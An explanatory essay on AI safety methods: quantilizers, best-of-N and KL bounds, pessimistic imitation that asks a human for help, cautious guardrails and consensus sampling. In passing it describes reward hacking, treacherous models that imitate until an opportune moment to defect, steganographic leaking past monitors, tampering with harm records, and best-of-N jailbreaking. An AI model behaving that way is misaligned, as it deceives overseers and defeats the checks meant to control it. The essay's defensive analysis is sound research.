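Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximizes expected utility.

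A quantilizer ranks all actions by expected reward and keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability. It then samples one of these in proportion to their base probabilities. If the base policy β is a model of human behavior and q is 0.1, the quantilizer does something from the top 10% of what a person might do.

Each action it keeps has probability β(a)/q, because dividing by q makes the probabilities sum to one. An action on the boundary may get less, and every lower-scoring action gets zero. So for every action,

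π(a) ≤ β(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any number from zero up. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives

E_π[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_β[c].

A quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. The proof works for any harm function c, so designers don't have to know which harms are possible or how to measure them. With q = 0.1, if the base policy takes an action one time in a billion, the quantilizer takes it at most one time in 100 million.

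The q-quantilizer also has the highest expected reward of any policy with this guarantee. Suppose designers require the expected harm to be at most 1/q times the base policy's for every possible harm function. One such function assigns a harm of 1 to a single action and 0 to all the others, so the requirement implies π(a) ≤ β(a)/q for each action a. The q-quantilizer maximizes expected reward under this cap because it gives the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

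An old objection to agents that settle for a good result instead of the best one is that they might build a maximizer to do the job. The cap also applies to building a maximizer, since that is itself an action, so a quantilizer does it at most 1/q times as often as the base policy does.

### How strict the selection should be

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns the limit on harm into a limit on lost utility. Suppose the proxy reward U never underestimates the true utility V, so the error X is never negative. Treating X as the harm gives

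E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − E_β[X]/q.

For example, suppose the error averages 0.01 under the base policy, and the proxy reward averages 0.5 over all actions, 0.9 over the top 10% and 0.95 over the top 1%. The guaranteed true utility is 0.49 for plain imitation, 0.80 for q = 0.1 and −0.05 for q = 0.01. Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% gains 0.05 in proxy reward but allows 0.9 more error. An online post, *When to use quantilization*, similarly concludes that quantilization is the best choice if some fairly common actions are much better than the average, and that imitation is best otherwise.

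The guarantee on utility fails if the proxy can overestimate or underestimate utility by any amount. Suppose 1% of the base policy's actions have a hidden harm of 1,000 and another 1% have a hidden benefit of 1,000, so the two cancel. A 0.1-quantilizer that happens to keep all the harmful actions and none of the beneficial ones causes an average hidden harm of 100. Carey proves that only exact imitation has a guarantee when errors in both directions are unbounded, and MIRI lists this problem among the known weaknesses of quantilizers. The problem is serious for an agent with wide influence, whose ordinary actions could have large effects of both kinds. The cap on the probability of any particular catastrophe still holds because it doesn't depend on the reward.

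### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses from the base policy, is much more common in practice. It can return a response of some harmful kind E only if at least one of the N samples is of that kind, and the chance of that is at most N times β(E). Therefore

π(E) ≤ N · β(E).

With N = 1,000, a one-in-a-billion response stays below one in a million, even if the reward model ranks it above everything else.

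Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities for the case where no two responses have the same score. Let F be the probability that a sample from the base policy scores no higher than response a. Best-of-N returns a if all N samples score at or below a, but not all of them strictly below it, which has probability

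π(a) = F^N − [F − β(a)]^N.

For an individually rare response, the density ratio is about N·F^(N−1), where F is the response's percentile expressed as a fraction. With N = 1,000, the ratio is nearly 1,000 for the best response but only about 0.04 for one at the 99th percentile.

Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives the KL divergence. Among the responses that best-of-N returns, ln F averages −1/N, so the divergence is

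ln N − (N − 1)/N,

or 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Researchers had often used this formula as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound, and that the true value can be far lower. If the base policy has only two responses, each with probability one half, the divergence can never exceed ln 2 = 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. It is nearly exact when the base policy is unlikely to produce the same response twice among the N samples.

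A quantilizer with q = 0.001 has the same cap of 1,000 as best-of-1,000 sampling, but its average choice ranks higher, at the 99.95th percentile of the base policy's responses compared with the 99.90th. Its KL divergence is 6.9 nats.

### Reinforcement learning at the same KL

A policy trained by reinforcement learning with the same KL divergence of 5.9 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion action to about 32%, according to the two-coin formula. This is roughly 300,000 times the limit for best-of-1,000, because best-of-N has to spread its divergence over all the top-scoring responses, while a policy limited only by KL divergence can concentrate it on one.

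The 32% is the worst case the budget allows, and training may not reach it. The difference also comes from how each method uses the reward. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so winning by a trillion points has the same effect as winning narrowly. This prevents catastrophic Goodhart, which depends on a few enormous scores.

A KL penalty gives similar protection if developers replace each reward with its percentile under the base policy. If the penalty has a small weight λ, the optimal policy's largest density ratio is then about 1/λ. With an arbitrary reward between 0 and 1, it can be as high as exp(1/λ). At λ = 0.1, these values are about 10 and 22,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) finds that the optimal policy for percentile rewards is almost the same as a variant of best-of-N that draws the number of samples from a Poisson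 distribution. When the two have the same average reward, their KL divergences differ by less than 0.007 nats.

### Caps multiply over many steps

The cap applies to whatever the system samples as a unit. If an agent draws two complete episodes and keeps the better one, no episode becomes more than twice as likely. If it instead applies a cap of 2 at each of thirty steps, a sequence can become up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) times as likely, which is enough to make a one-in-a-billion sequence certain.

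In the earlier example of thirty choices, the required option has a probability of one half each time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that ranks this option first will always choose it. Best-of-2 does somewhat better because it picks the option only when at least one of its two samples contains it, which happens 75% of the time. The full sequence then has a probability of 0.018%, which is still about 190,000 times its probability under the base policy.

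A larger cap on each message gives protection for fewer messages. If a chatbot picks the best of 1,000 candidates for every message, the combined cap reaches a billion after three messages, so it no longer rules out behavior that had a one-in-a-billion chance. Beirami and colleagues also discuss a method that chooses among candidates for each block of text instead of for the whole response, and generally gets similar results with about a tenth as many samples. With eight candidates per block, ten blocks can multiply a probability by as much as 1.07 billion.

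MIRI notes that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. But the multiplication across steps doesn't always matter. If the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps, and no choice changes the situations that follow, the total expected harm is still at most 1/q times the base policy's. This bound fails for harm that comes from a combination of steps, such as a series of innocent-looking edits that together open a security hole.

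Capping the density ratio over whole episodes would prevent this, but the agent would then need N complete episodes to choose from. A chatbot can easily generate N answers, but an agent that sends emails and moves money can't undo the episodes it rejects. It would have to simulate them, and the simulation could be wrong about the consequences that matter.

### A cap around a flawed anchor

Suppose humans would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1/10,002, as Laplace's rule does after 10,000 observations without it. A quantilizer with a cap of 1,000 can take the action 10% of the time. Best-of-1,000 sampling takes it 9.5% of the time if the action scores highest. After only ten such observations, the imitator's probability is 1/12, and a quantilizer with a cap of 12 can take the action every time.

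If designers need the probability of the action to stay below one in a million, even N = 1 is too high, because the imitator alone takes the action about once in 10,000 attempts. The guarantee on expected harm is also only relative to the imitator's expected harm.

A cap of 1,000 corresponds to about 10 bits. It therefore helps against the switch to simple behavior after an unprecedented event, which takes 30 bits, but gives almost no protection if the imitator assigns a switch a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ or more.

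Attackers already use repeated sampling to find a model's rare failures. Beirami and colleagues cite two studies that used best-of-N effectively to get past a model's safety training. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in 10,002 attempts, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of seeing it.

### Tests of quantilizers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states, such as a robot that receives an inflated reward in the shower. A maximizer may settle in one of these states and earn no true reward. The paper's quantilizing agent explores every state and then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ.

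Suppose at most k of n states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have an observed reward of δ or more. With the best choice of δ, the agent's average true reward is at least (1 − √(k/n))². If one of 100 states is corrupt, the best δ is 0.9, and at least ten states have an observed reward of 0.9 or more. The agent then has at least a 90% chance of picking an uncorrupted state, whose true reward is also at least 0.9, so its average true reward is at least 0.81. If 25 of the states are corrupt, the guarantee falls to 0.25.

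This agent does not use a model of human behavior. It treats all high-reward states as equally likely, so its safety depends on how many of them are corrupt. That seems a weak safeguard for an agent with access to a computer, where a single bug might produce a high score in thousands of slightly different ways. Under a human base policy, the total probability of all those variants is only the probability that a person would exploit the bug.

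Carey tested quantilizers with human demonstrations on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that an optimizer could exploit:

| Task | Proxy reward | What the reinforcement learner did |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley to a finish line | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Make a simulated robot hop forward | How far it leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
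| Play video pinball without a known trick | The game's score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers were neural networks that imitated only the best-scoring demonstrations. They achieved better true performance than the reinforcement learners on all three tasks, but only the strictest quantilizer, which used the top 1% of demonstrations, clearly beat plain imitation, and only on the hopping task. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task where the theory's guarantee applied, because the hidden part of the reward could only lower the score.

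One likely reason is a shortage of data. The pinball dataset had 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% is about four games. A network trained on so few games must also extrapolate to most situations, and nothing keeps its action probabilities there within 1/q times the human probabilities. The experiment therefore tests whether imitating the best demonstrations is useful, but provides little evidence about the cap.

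### Reward hacking with best-of-N

Even if a cap on the density ratio keeps rare responses rare, the system can still choose bad responses that are common under the base policy. If 1% of the base policy's responses are poor but the reward model scores them above all the others, best-of-1,000 sampling returns one of them more than 99.99% of the time.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this problem. The chi-squared bound on reward error also applies to best-of-N. If ε² is again the reward model's mean squared error under the base policy, the average error among the selected responses is at most √N·ε, because no density ratio exceeds N. With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.5 at N = 25. A larger N also makes the system more likely to find a good response, so performance can rise before it falls.

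Huang and colleagues prove that, for any large N, there is a problem where best-of-N loses roughly √N·ε compared with a good policy that the base model covers well. Even with the best choice of N, its loss can be about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method loses only about ε. If ε is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-N, samples approximately from the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty. It draws N responses and uses their scores to estimate the constant c in that policy's formula. It then considers the responses one at a time, accepting each with probability proportional to max(0, U − c). For rewards between 0 and R, the largest density ratio is about R/λ, however large N becomes. Extra samples make the approximation more accurate without making the optimization stronger. Developers can therefore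 set the cap through λ and use as much computation as they have available, whereas in best-of-N, N controls both. Using the same procedure to sample from the KL-penalized optimum could require exponentially many samples in R/λ.

The researchers compared the two methods on mathematics and chemistry questions. These are the changes in accuracy relative to the base model, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, on a set of grade-school mathematics problems with N = 8,192:

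| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The margins of error are about one percentage point. Pessimism clearly helps with the weakest reward model and makes little difference with the better ones. On the other tasks, many of the differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favors pessimism somewhat, because it uses the best penalty weight for pessimism but a fixed, very large N for best-of-N.

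### Softer and more cautious selection

Other researchers keep the N samples but change how the system chooses among them. Whatever rule it uses, the system still returns one of the N samples, so the cap holds and no response can become more than N times as likely.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it can reject better responses that are only slightly unusual. Its method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so the method lowers their scores. On grade-school mathematics, the method's accuracy kept improving as N grew, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell. This is a sensible way to detect unfamiliar text, but a response that looks familiar can still be harmful.

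Soft best-of-N picks a sample at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its score, so a single overrated response doesn't always win. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. The robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time without selection, and soft selection among 75 candidates added about 8 to 9 percentage points at good settings. Very soft selection lost most of that gain. No setting was best for both safety and task success under every kind of scoring error, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation. Another concern is that increases in probability multiply over a robot's successive decisions. Choosing among 75 candidates each time can make a particular sequence of five decisions more than two billion times as likely.

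Khalaf and colleagues look for the point where stronger selection starts to lower the average true reward. They prove that under fairly general conditions, this average has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It can rise and then fall, fall and then rise, only rise, or only fall, although they call the rise and fall inevitable in their abstract. A single turning point is easy to locate, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores.

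One test used a proxy that was wrong only for the top-scoring 5% of 60,000 responses. Well-tuned soft selection earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. A more realistic test used small reward models trained on a larger one's preferences, with 25% of the labels wrong in some runs. When reward hacking occurred, tuning the soft selection prevented the decline in true reward. When the small model's scores always conflicted with the larger model's, the best setting was no selection at all.

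HedgeTune needs true scores, which developers can sometimes get from a slower and more expensive judge. It also tunes for average quality. The realistic test used 12,600 responses per prompt, and a harmful response with a probability of one in a million would be absent from about 99% of such samples. The N that maximizes average reward may therefore be far higher than the N at which a rare harm becomes unacceptably likely.

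## Pessimistic imitation that asks for help

Stronger divergences and caps on the density ratio measure closeness to the base policy β, so they don't correct β's errors. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that errs in the safer direction. It is designed never to give an action more probability than the human would, and it uses the leftover probability to ask the human to act.

### From several models to one cautious policy

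Like the Bayes mixture, the imitator keeps many weighted models of the human, but only actions that she chose count as evidence. At each step the imitator does the following:

1. Rank the models by posterior weight, from highest to lowest.
2. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
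4. With whatever probability remains, let the human choose.

The threshold α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more models. The number kept is never more than 1/α, because the nth model on the list has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n models.

Suppose three models make these predictions about three actions:

| | Weight | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
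| Model 1 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 | 10% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Bayes mixture | | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |

With α = 0.05, the imitator keeps all three models. It takes A 70% of the time and B 10% of the time, and asks the human the other 20%. The Bayes mixture takes C 3% of the time because Model 2 gives C a positive probability. The pessimistic imitator never takes C on its own because Models 1 and 3 give it zero probability. If Model 2 is right, C still happens 2% of the time, but only when the imitator asks and the human chooses it.

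Raising α to 0.2 drops Model 3, and the imitator then asks for help only 10% of the time. At α = 0.5, only Model 1 remains, so the imitator copies it and never asks.

### The theorems and their conditions

Every result assumes realizability, as the Bayesian guarantee does. If the true human policy τ has prior weight w, then τ stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

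The reason is that when the human generates the data, the chance that the evidence ever misleads by a factor of k is at most 1/k, just as a gambler playing a fair game has at most a 1/k chance of ever multiplying her stake by k. The true model's weight can fall from w to α only if the evidence misleads by a factor of w/α. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance that the weight ever falls that far is at most one in a thousand. Until that happens, the lowest probability for any action is no higher than the human's own.

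The imitator also asks less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Because the sum of θ³ is finite, θ can't stay above any fixed level forever. The total number of questions can still be infinite. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the human would answer about 2,000 questions in the first million steps, and the questions would never stop. θ is cubed because the proof bounds the squared disagreement among models at steps where the human acts, and she acts only with probability θ, which adds a third factor.

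As long as τ remains among the kept models, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the human's. The total KL divergence of the imitator from the human grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3), so the average per step falls to zero. This is the direction that matters for safety, whereas the Bayesian guarantee bounds the reverse direction.

The last theorem shows that an event stays unlikely under the imitator if it would be unlikely with the human acting the whole time. However, the bound on its probability under the imitator is weak. If p is the event's probability under the human, the bound shrinks like 1/[ln(1/p)]³ as p approaches zero, so squaring an already tiny p lowers the bound only about eightfold.

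Events can become more likely than they would be under the human alone because her choices add to the imitator's. Suppose the human would take an action half the time and every kept model agrees, but the models disagree about the alternatives, so the probability of asking for help, θ, is 0.2. The imitator takes the action with probability 0.5, and the human takes it in half of the remaining 20% of cases, for a total of 0.6. Over thirty such steps, the probability of a sequence rises from about one in a billion to about one in 4.5 million. In general, one step can multiply an action's probability by at most 1 + θ, so an action the human would never take keeps a probability of exactly zero.

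The theorems on KL divergence and unlikely events also require what Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call fairness, which means that an action must have the same effect whoever chose it. This condition fails if a client treats an email differently after learning that software wrote it.

In exchange, the method doesn't require the environment to restart, as earlier formal work on imitation did. This is valuable because a sales representative, for example, can't restart a relationship with a client after a bad email.

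### A simulated travel agency

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the imitator with an agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, she decides which of four features, such as a Michelin star, the restaurant should have. She includes each feature with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 that depends on the client. Three clients and four features make twelve probabilities, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of her. A client quits once the recommendations are at least 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the right one.

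In 20 runs with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the human an average of about 487 times per 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Clients make requests on only three eighths of the steps, so the human handled about 4% of the requests.

The small α makes the imitator very cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the model with nearly all the weight assigned a 22% probability to a certain combination of features for the second client. Another model, with about one four-millionth of the weight, assigned it 11%, and the imitator used 11%.

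The evidence needed to drop rival values explains most of the 487 questions. When a feature's true probability is 1/3, each answer gives an average of 1/3 bit of evidence against the rival value of 2/3. Dropping a rival at α = 10⁻¹⁴ takes about 46.5 bits, or about 140 answers per client and 420 for all three. The number of questions in this test should therefore grow only with the logarithm of 1/α.

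The test shows that the algorithm can work much better than its theorems guarantee, at least when the true human is one of half a million simple models. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the true sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The guarantee about unlikely events rules nothing out here unless the human's probability for the event is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

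### The repaired KL guarantee

Cohen and colleagues propose using the pessimistic imitator as the anchor for an optimized policy. Let ν(a) be the lowest probability that any kept model gives action a. While the true policy τ is among them, ν(a) ≤ τ(a) for every action, and therefore

π(a) · ln[π(a)/ν(a)] ≥ π(a) · ln[π(a)/τ(a)].

Summing over actions gives KL(π||ν) ≥ KL(π||τ). The inequality holds at every step, so it holds for a whole episode. A policy within b nats of the anchor is therefore within b nats of the human, a guarantee that the original safety argument lacked.

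In the three-model example, a policy that always takes C is only 3.5 nats from the Bayes mixture but infinitely far from the pessimistic anchor. A policy that always takes B, which all three models allow, is 2.1 nats from the mixture and only slightly farther, 2.3 nats, from the anchor.

The new anchor also changes what happens after an unprecedented event. Suppose a program predicts that the human will switch to reward-seeking after such an event. In a Bayes mixture, that program makes the switch more likely. Under the new anchor, adding it to the kept models can only lower the probability of each action. If the program predicts "approve every request" with certainty and the true model predicts a different action with certainty, every action gets a probability of zero and the system has to ask the human for help. The human's answer then eliminates the false program. A program with too little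 weight to be kept has no effect.

Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". A Bayesian anchor firmly forbids an action only when the imitator's evidence establishes that the human would never take it, whereas the pessimistic anchor forbids an action whenever the evidence leaves that possibility open.

The argument requires that the agent's actions not count as evidence about the human. If they did, an agent could push the true model out of the set by acting differently from it. The 2022 algorithm updates its weights only on the human's choices. The later proposal defines the weights over the whole history and assumes that humans produced all of it, so an implementation would have to exclude the agent's actions when updating the weights.

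Even a perfect repair leaves the weaknesses of KL divergence itself, so actions the human takes very rarely can still become common. The guarantee is strongest for actions the human would never take.

### When no action is allowed

The anchor's probabilities sum to 1 − θ instead of 1, so a policy that always acts has a divergence of at least ln[1/(1 − θ)] at each step. When θ is 0.2, this minimum is 0.22 nats, and about 45 such steps would use up a budget of 10 nats. If the kept models have no action in common, every policy that acts has an infinite divergence.

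Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act. Designers can assign zero utility to unfinished histories, which encourages the optimizer to act whenever its budget allows. Ideally, a human acts whenever the optimizer declines.

Asking for help requires someone who is available and a situation where waiting is safe. A car at highway speed can't pause for an answer. Michael Cohen's 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presented the imitator. In an online discussion of the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the possibility that many careful systems would all stop at the same time. An optimizer can also lead people into situations they would never have reached alone, where the guarantee depends on their judgment.

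### Realizability and the choice of α

If the true policy is not among the models, the lowest probability can be too high. Suppose the human in the example would never take B, but the lowest probability that any of the three models gives it is 0.1. The imitator then takes B 10% of the time, and an optimizer allowed a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the imitator can always take it. Taking the minimum corrects errors that only some of the models make, not errors that they all share. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think it plausible that the imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the best available model of the human rarely does, but they do not prove it.

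Widening the class of models to satisfy realizability also spreads the prior weight more thinly. The threshold α should be a few orders of magnitude below w, the weight of the true policy, but nobody knows w, and the paper offers no general method for estimating it. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound on how much the imitator asks for help grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w.

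Starting with a long run of human demonstrations helps, because the posterior weights can serve as the new prior. If this raises w to one half, setting α to 0.0005 keeps the true model with a probability of at least 99.9%. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help is at most about 2.4 × 10¹⁶. This bound still allows the system to ask with a probability of 10% or more on about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ tokens, so the theorem gives no practical assurance that the questions will become rare.

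### How many questions are unavoidable

Christiano gave a case where the system must ask many questions. Suppose it has N equally weighted models, one of which is true, and faces N decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the false models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one false model predicts a wrong action and the rest predict the correct one. The system can't tell these cases apart, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows like 1/w, where w is the true model's weight, and Christiano thought w could be below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a model of a human.

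Cohen agreed that no algorithm could do better in this case, but considered the case unrealistic. Most wrong models would mispredict the next paragraph that a person writes, so each answer would eliminate a large share of them. The number of questions would then grow only with the logarithm of 1/w, at least until the only wrong models left were those that predict the human correctly until an opportune moment to err. After that, the number of questions would depend on the ratio of these models' total weight to the true model's weight.

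The two disagreed about this ratio. Christiano would not be surprised if the intended model took 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, which would make the ratio about 10³⁰. Cohen expected treacherous models to be longer, because they must compute what the human would do and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a short program might generate a long model of the human and then run it, so part of a program can be longer than the whole.

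Cohen's argument is convincing for rival models made by adding an exception to the true model, which always have less weight than the original. It doesn't cover a goal-directed program that finds its own compact way to predict people. The disagreement then depends on whether someone could extract that prediction method without the goals, and neither side proved that this is possible or impossible.

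Another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, sketched a rule that asks for help less often. It assumes two possible actions, models that make definite predictions, a true model with a weight of at least δ, and malign models with a combined weight of at most ε. The system acts if the models predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, or if all remaining models predict the same action. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ, or about a thousand if ε is one in a million and δ is one in a billion. Christiano accepted this result but expected the ratio ε/δ to be squared when people act partly at random, giving about a million questions.

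Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six published arguments that advanced imitators threaten human extinction. If they are right, pessimism and requests for help are less necessary for plain imitation. The case for a pessimistic anchor is stronger when an optimizer searches for rare behavior that a plain imitator would almost never sample.

### Pessimism about the world

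The minimum rule came from an earlier reward-seeking agent, described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The agent ranks its models of the world by weight and keeps enough of the top ones to cover a chosen share of the total weight, such as 95%. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward across these models and picks the policy for which that value is highest. A human mentor takes over at random moments, more often when the mentor seems likely to get more reward, and always when the lowest expected reward is zero for every policy.

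The safety proof uses a modified copy of the true world-model that is identical until an event E happens and gives zero reward forever afterward. If the agent retains this copy among its models, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks for help. The same kind of modified copy that makes the Bayesian anchor unreliable makes this agent cautious.

The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by itself is at most (1 − s)/(c·w), where s is the share covered, w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and c is the copy's weight as a fraction of the true model's. If c and w are each one in a thousand, guaranteeing a probability of at most 1% requires s to be at least 99.999999%. If s is 95%, the bound is above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also requires that a program can recognize E within the computing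 limits of the agent's models.

A corollary titled "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" covers actions that the mentor would never take. If a program within those limits can identify these actions, the probability that the agent never takes any of them approaches 1 as s approaches 1.

Unlike the imitator, this agent doesn't converge to the human mentor's behavior. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. At any level of pessimism, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, so an observer could distinguish it from the mentor. Its long-run performance is at least as good as the mentor's, but the 2020 proofs don't establish how long this takes. Ebtekar and Cohen improve on this by proving that their agent's total shortfall from its best mentor grows more slowly than time.

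Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same caution to predictions of harm by proposing a guardrail that rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. Suppose three theories with weights of 60%, 30% and 10% put that probability at 0.1%, 0.2% and 30%. Their weighted average is about 3%, but the cautious estimate is 30%. The guardrail could stop a harmful action that people sometimes take, which the imitator can't do. But the guardrail needs data about what counts as harm, and an agent might learn to tamper with how harm gets recorded. The true theory must again have some prior weight.

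### Approximating the imitator

Restricting the models to programs that run in linear time makes the pessimistic imitator computable, but running it would still take far too much computation. Cohen and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to approximate it tractably, and that no leading language model has been trained this way. They therefore have no experiments that use it as an anchor.

Evan Hubinger, another participant in the 2021 discussion, thought most of the danger lies in how neural network training differs from Bayesian updating. Christiano added that efficient learning methods probably run one hypothesis most of the time, since running all the plausible ones could multiply the compute needed for every prediction.

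The obvious substitute is an ensemble of networks trained to imitate the same people. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite earlier experiments in which an imitator became more robust by handing control to the demonstrator when the members of an ensemble disagreed. Those experiments used environments that restart, where a mistake affects only one episode. For catastrophic risks, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles without a strong argument that the members cover all the relevant possibilities.

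Taking the minimum of the ensemble members' probabilities blocks a harmful action if at least one member rules it out. Suppose the ensemble has five members drawn independently from the plausible models. If models that rule out the action have half the weight, there is about a 3% chance that none of the five rules it out. If they have a tenth of the weight, the chance is about 59%. Networks trained on the same data by the same method probably share more errors than independent draws would, so the real chances could be higher.

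## Requiring agreement among several models

An ensemble of a few trained networks can approximate the pessimistic imitator's minimum, but Cohen and colleagues warn that it may miss relevant possibilities. Suppose an office worker's records are equally consistent with her never disabling the monitoring and with her disabling it if a manager asked. Five networks trained from different random starting points could all learn that she would disable it if asked. Taking the minimum of their probabilities would then allow the act, although the data don't settle whether she would do it.

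Training and storing several large networks also takes a lot of compute and memory. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate a robot policy's uncertainty from a single network. They prove that the estimate from BayesDiff, an earlier single-network method, shrinks as the robot computes each action in finer steps. In a small test with 100 steps, BayesDiff's estimate was 1/46 of the variance the researchers found by running 4,000 variants of the network, while their own method's estimate was within 1% of that variance. But the variants differed only in the network's last layer, so they probably cover fewer explanations than separately trained networks would.

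### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that works if some of the models are safe, even if nobody knows which. Designers choose k models, a number s of them that they hope are safe, and a limit of R attempts. For each prompt, the method does the following:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and sample a response from it.
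2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives that response.
3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest values divided by the mean of all k.
4. After a rejection, try again. After R rejections, abstain.

With three models and s = 2, if the models give an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the two lowest average 0.015 and all three average 0.02, so the method accepts the answer 75% of the time. If instead one model always writes a particular program with a hidden vulnerability, and the other two each write it one time in a million, the method accepts the program about three times in a million.

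Kalai and colleagues designed the method for flaws that inspection can't find. For example, a model can use steganography to hide a message in an ordinary-looking image, and cryptographers have proved that some of these messages can't be detected from the image alone. Comparing the models' probabilities can still expose the message, because the model that hid it assigns that exact image a far higher probability than the other models do.

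### The bound on risk

In one attempt, the chance of sampling a response y is the mean of its k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that mean, so the chance of returning y in one attempt is

g(y) = the mean of the s lowest probabilities of y.

No other choice of s models gives y a lower average probability, so g(y) is at most the average under the s models that are safest overall. Summing over all unsafe responses shows that one attempt returns an unsafe response with a probability no higher than the average risk of those s models. With R attempts,

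risk ≤ R · (average risk of the s safest models).

Suppose one of three models has a one in a million risk of giving an unsafe response, another has a three in a million risk, and the third is always unsafe. The two safest have an average risk of two in a million, so with R = 10 the risk is at most 10 times that, or one in 50,000. Picking one of the three models at random would give a risk of about 33%. The proof works for any set of unsafe responses, so designers don't have to define the set. The guarantee amounts to capping the density ratio at R, relative to the average of the safe models.

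The same cap means that a malicious model can communicate at most log₂(R + 1) bits through a response, or 4 bits when R = 15. The limit applies to each response separately, so after 17 responses it no longer rules out the leak of a 67-bit number.

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all responses, which is the chance that an attempt returns a response. The method abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Z depends on the overlap between the safe models. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all responses, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the second-lowest probability of each response is at least the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities. Z is then at least 0.1, so the method abstains at most 35% of the time with R = 10 and at most 1% with R = 44.

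More attempts can raise the risk, but only up to a limit. The worst-case multiplier is [1 − (1 − Z)^R]/Z, which never exceeds 1/Z. If Z is 0.1, the risk stays below 10 times the safe average even with R = 44. Designers usually don't know Z, but they can use the simpler bound of R without it.

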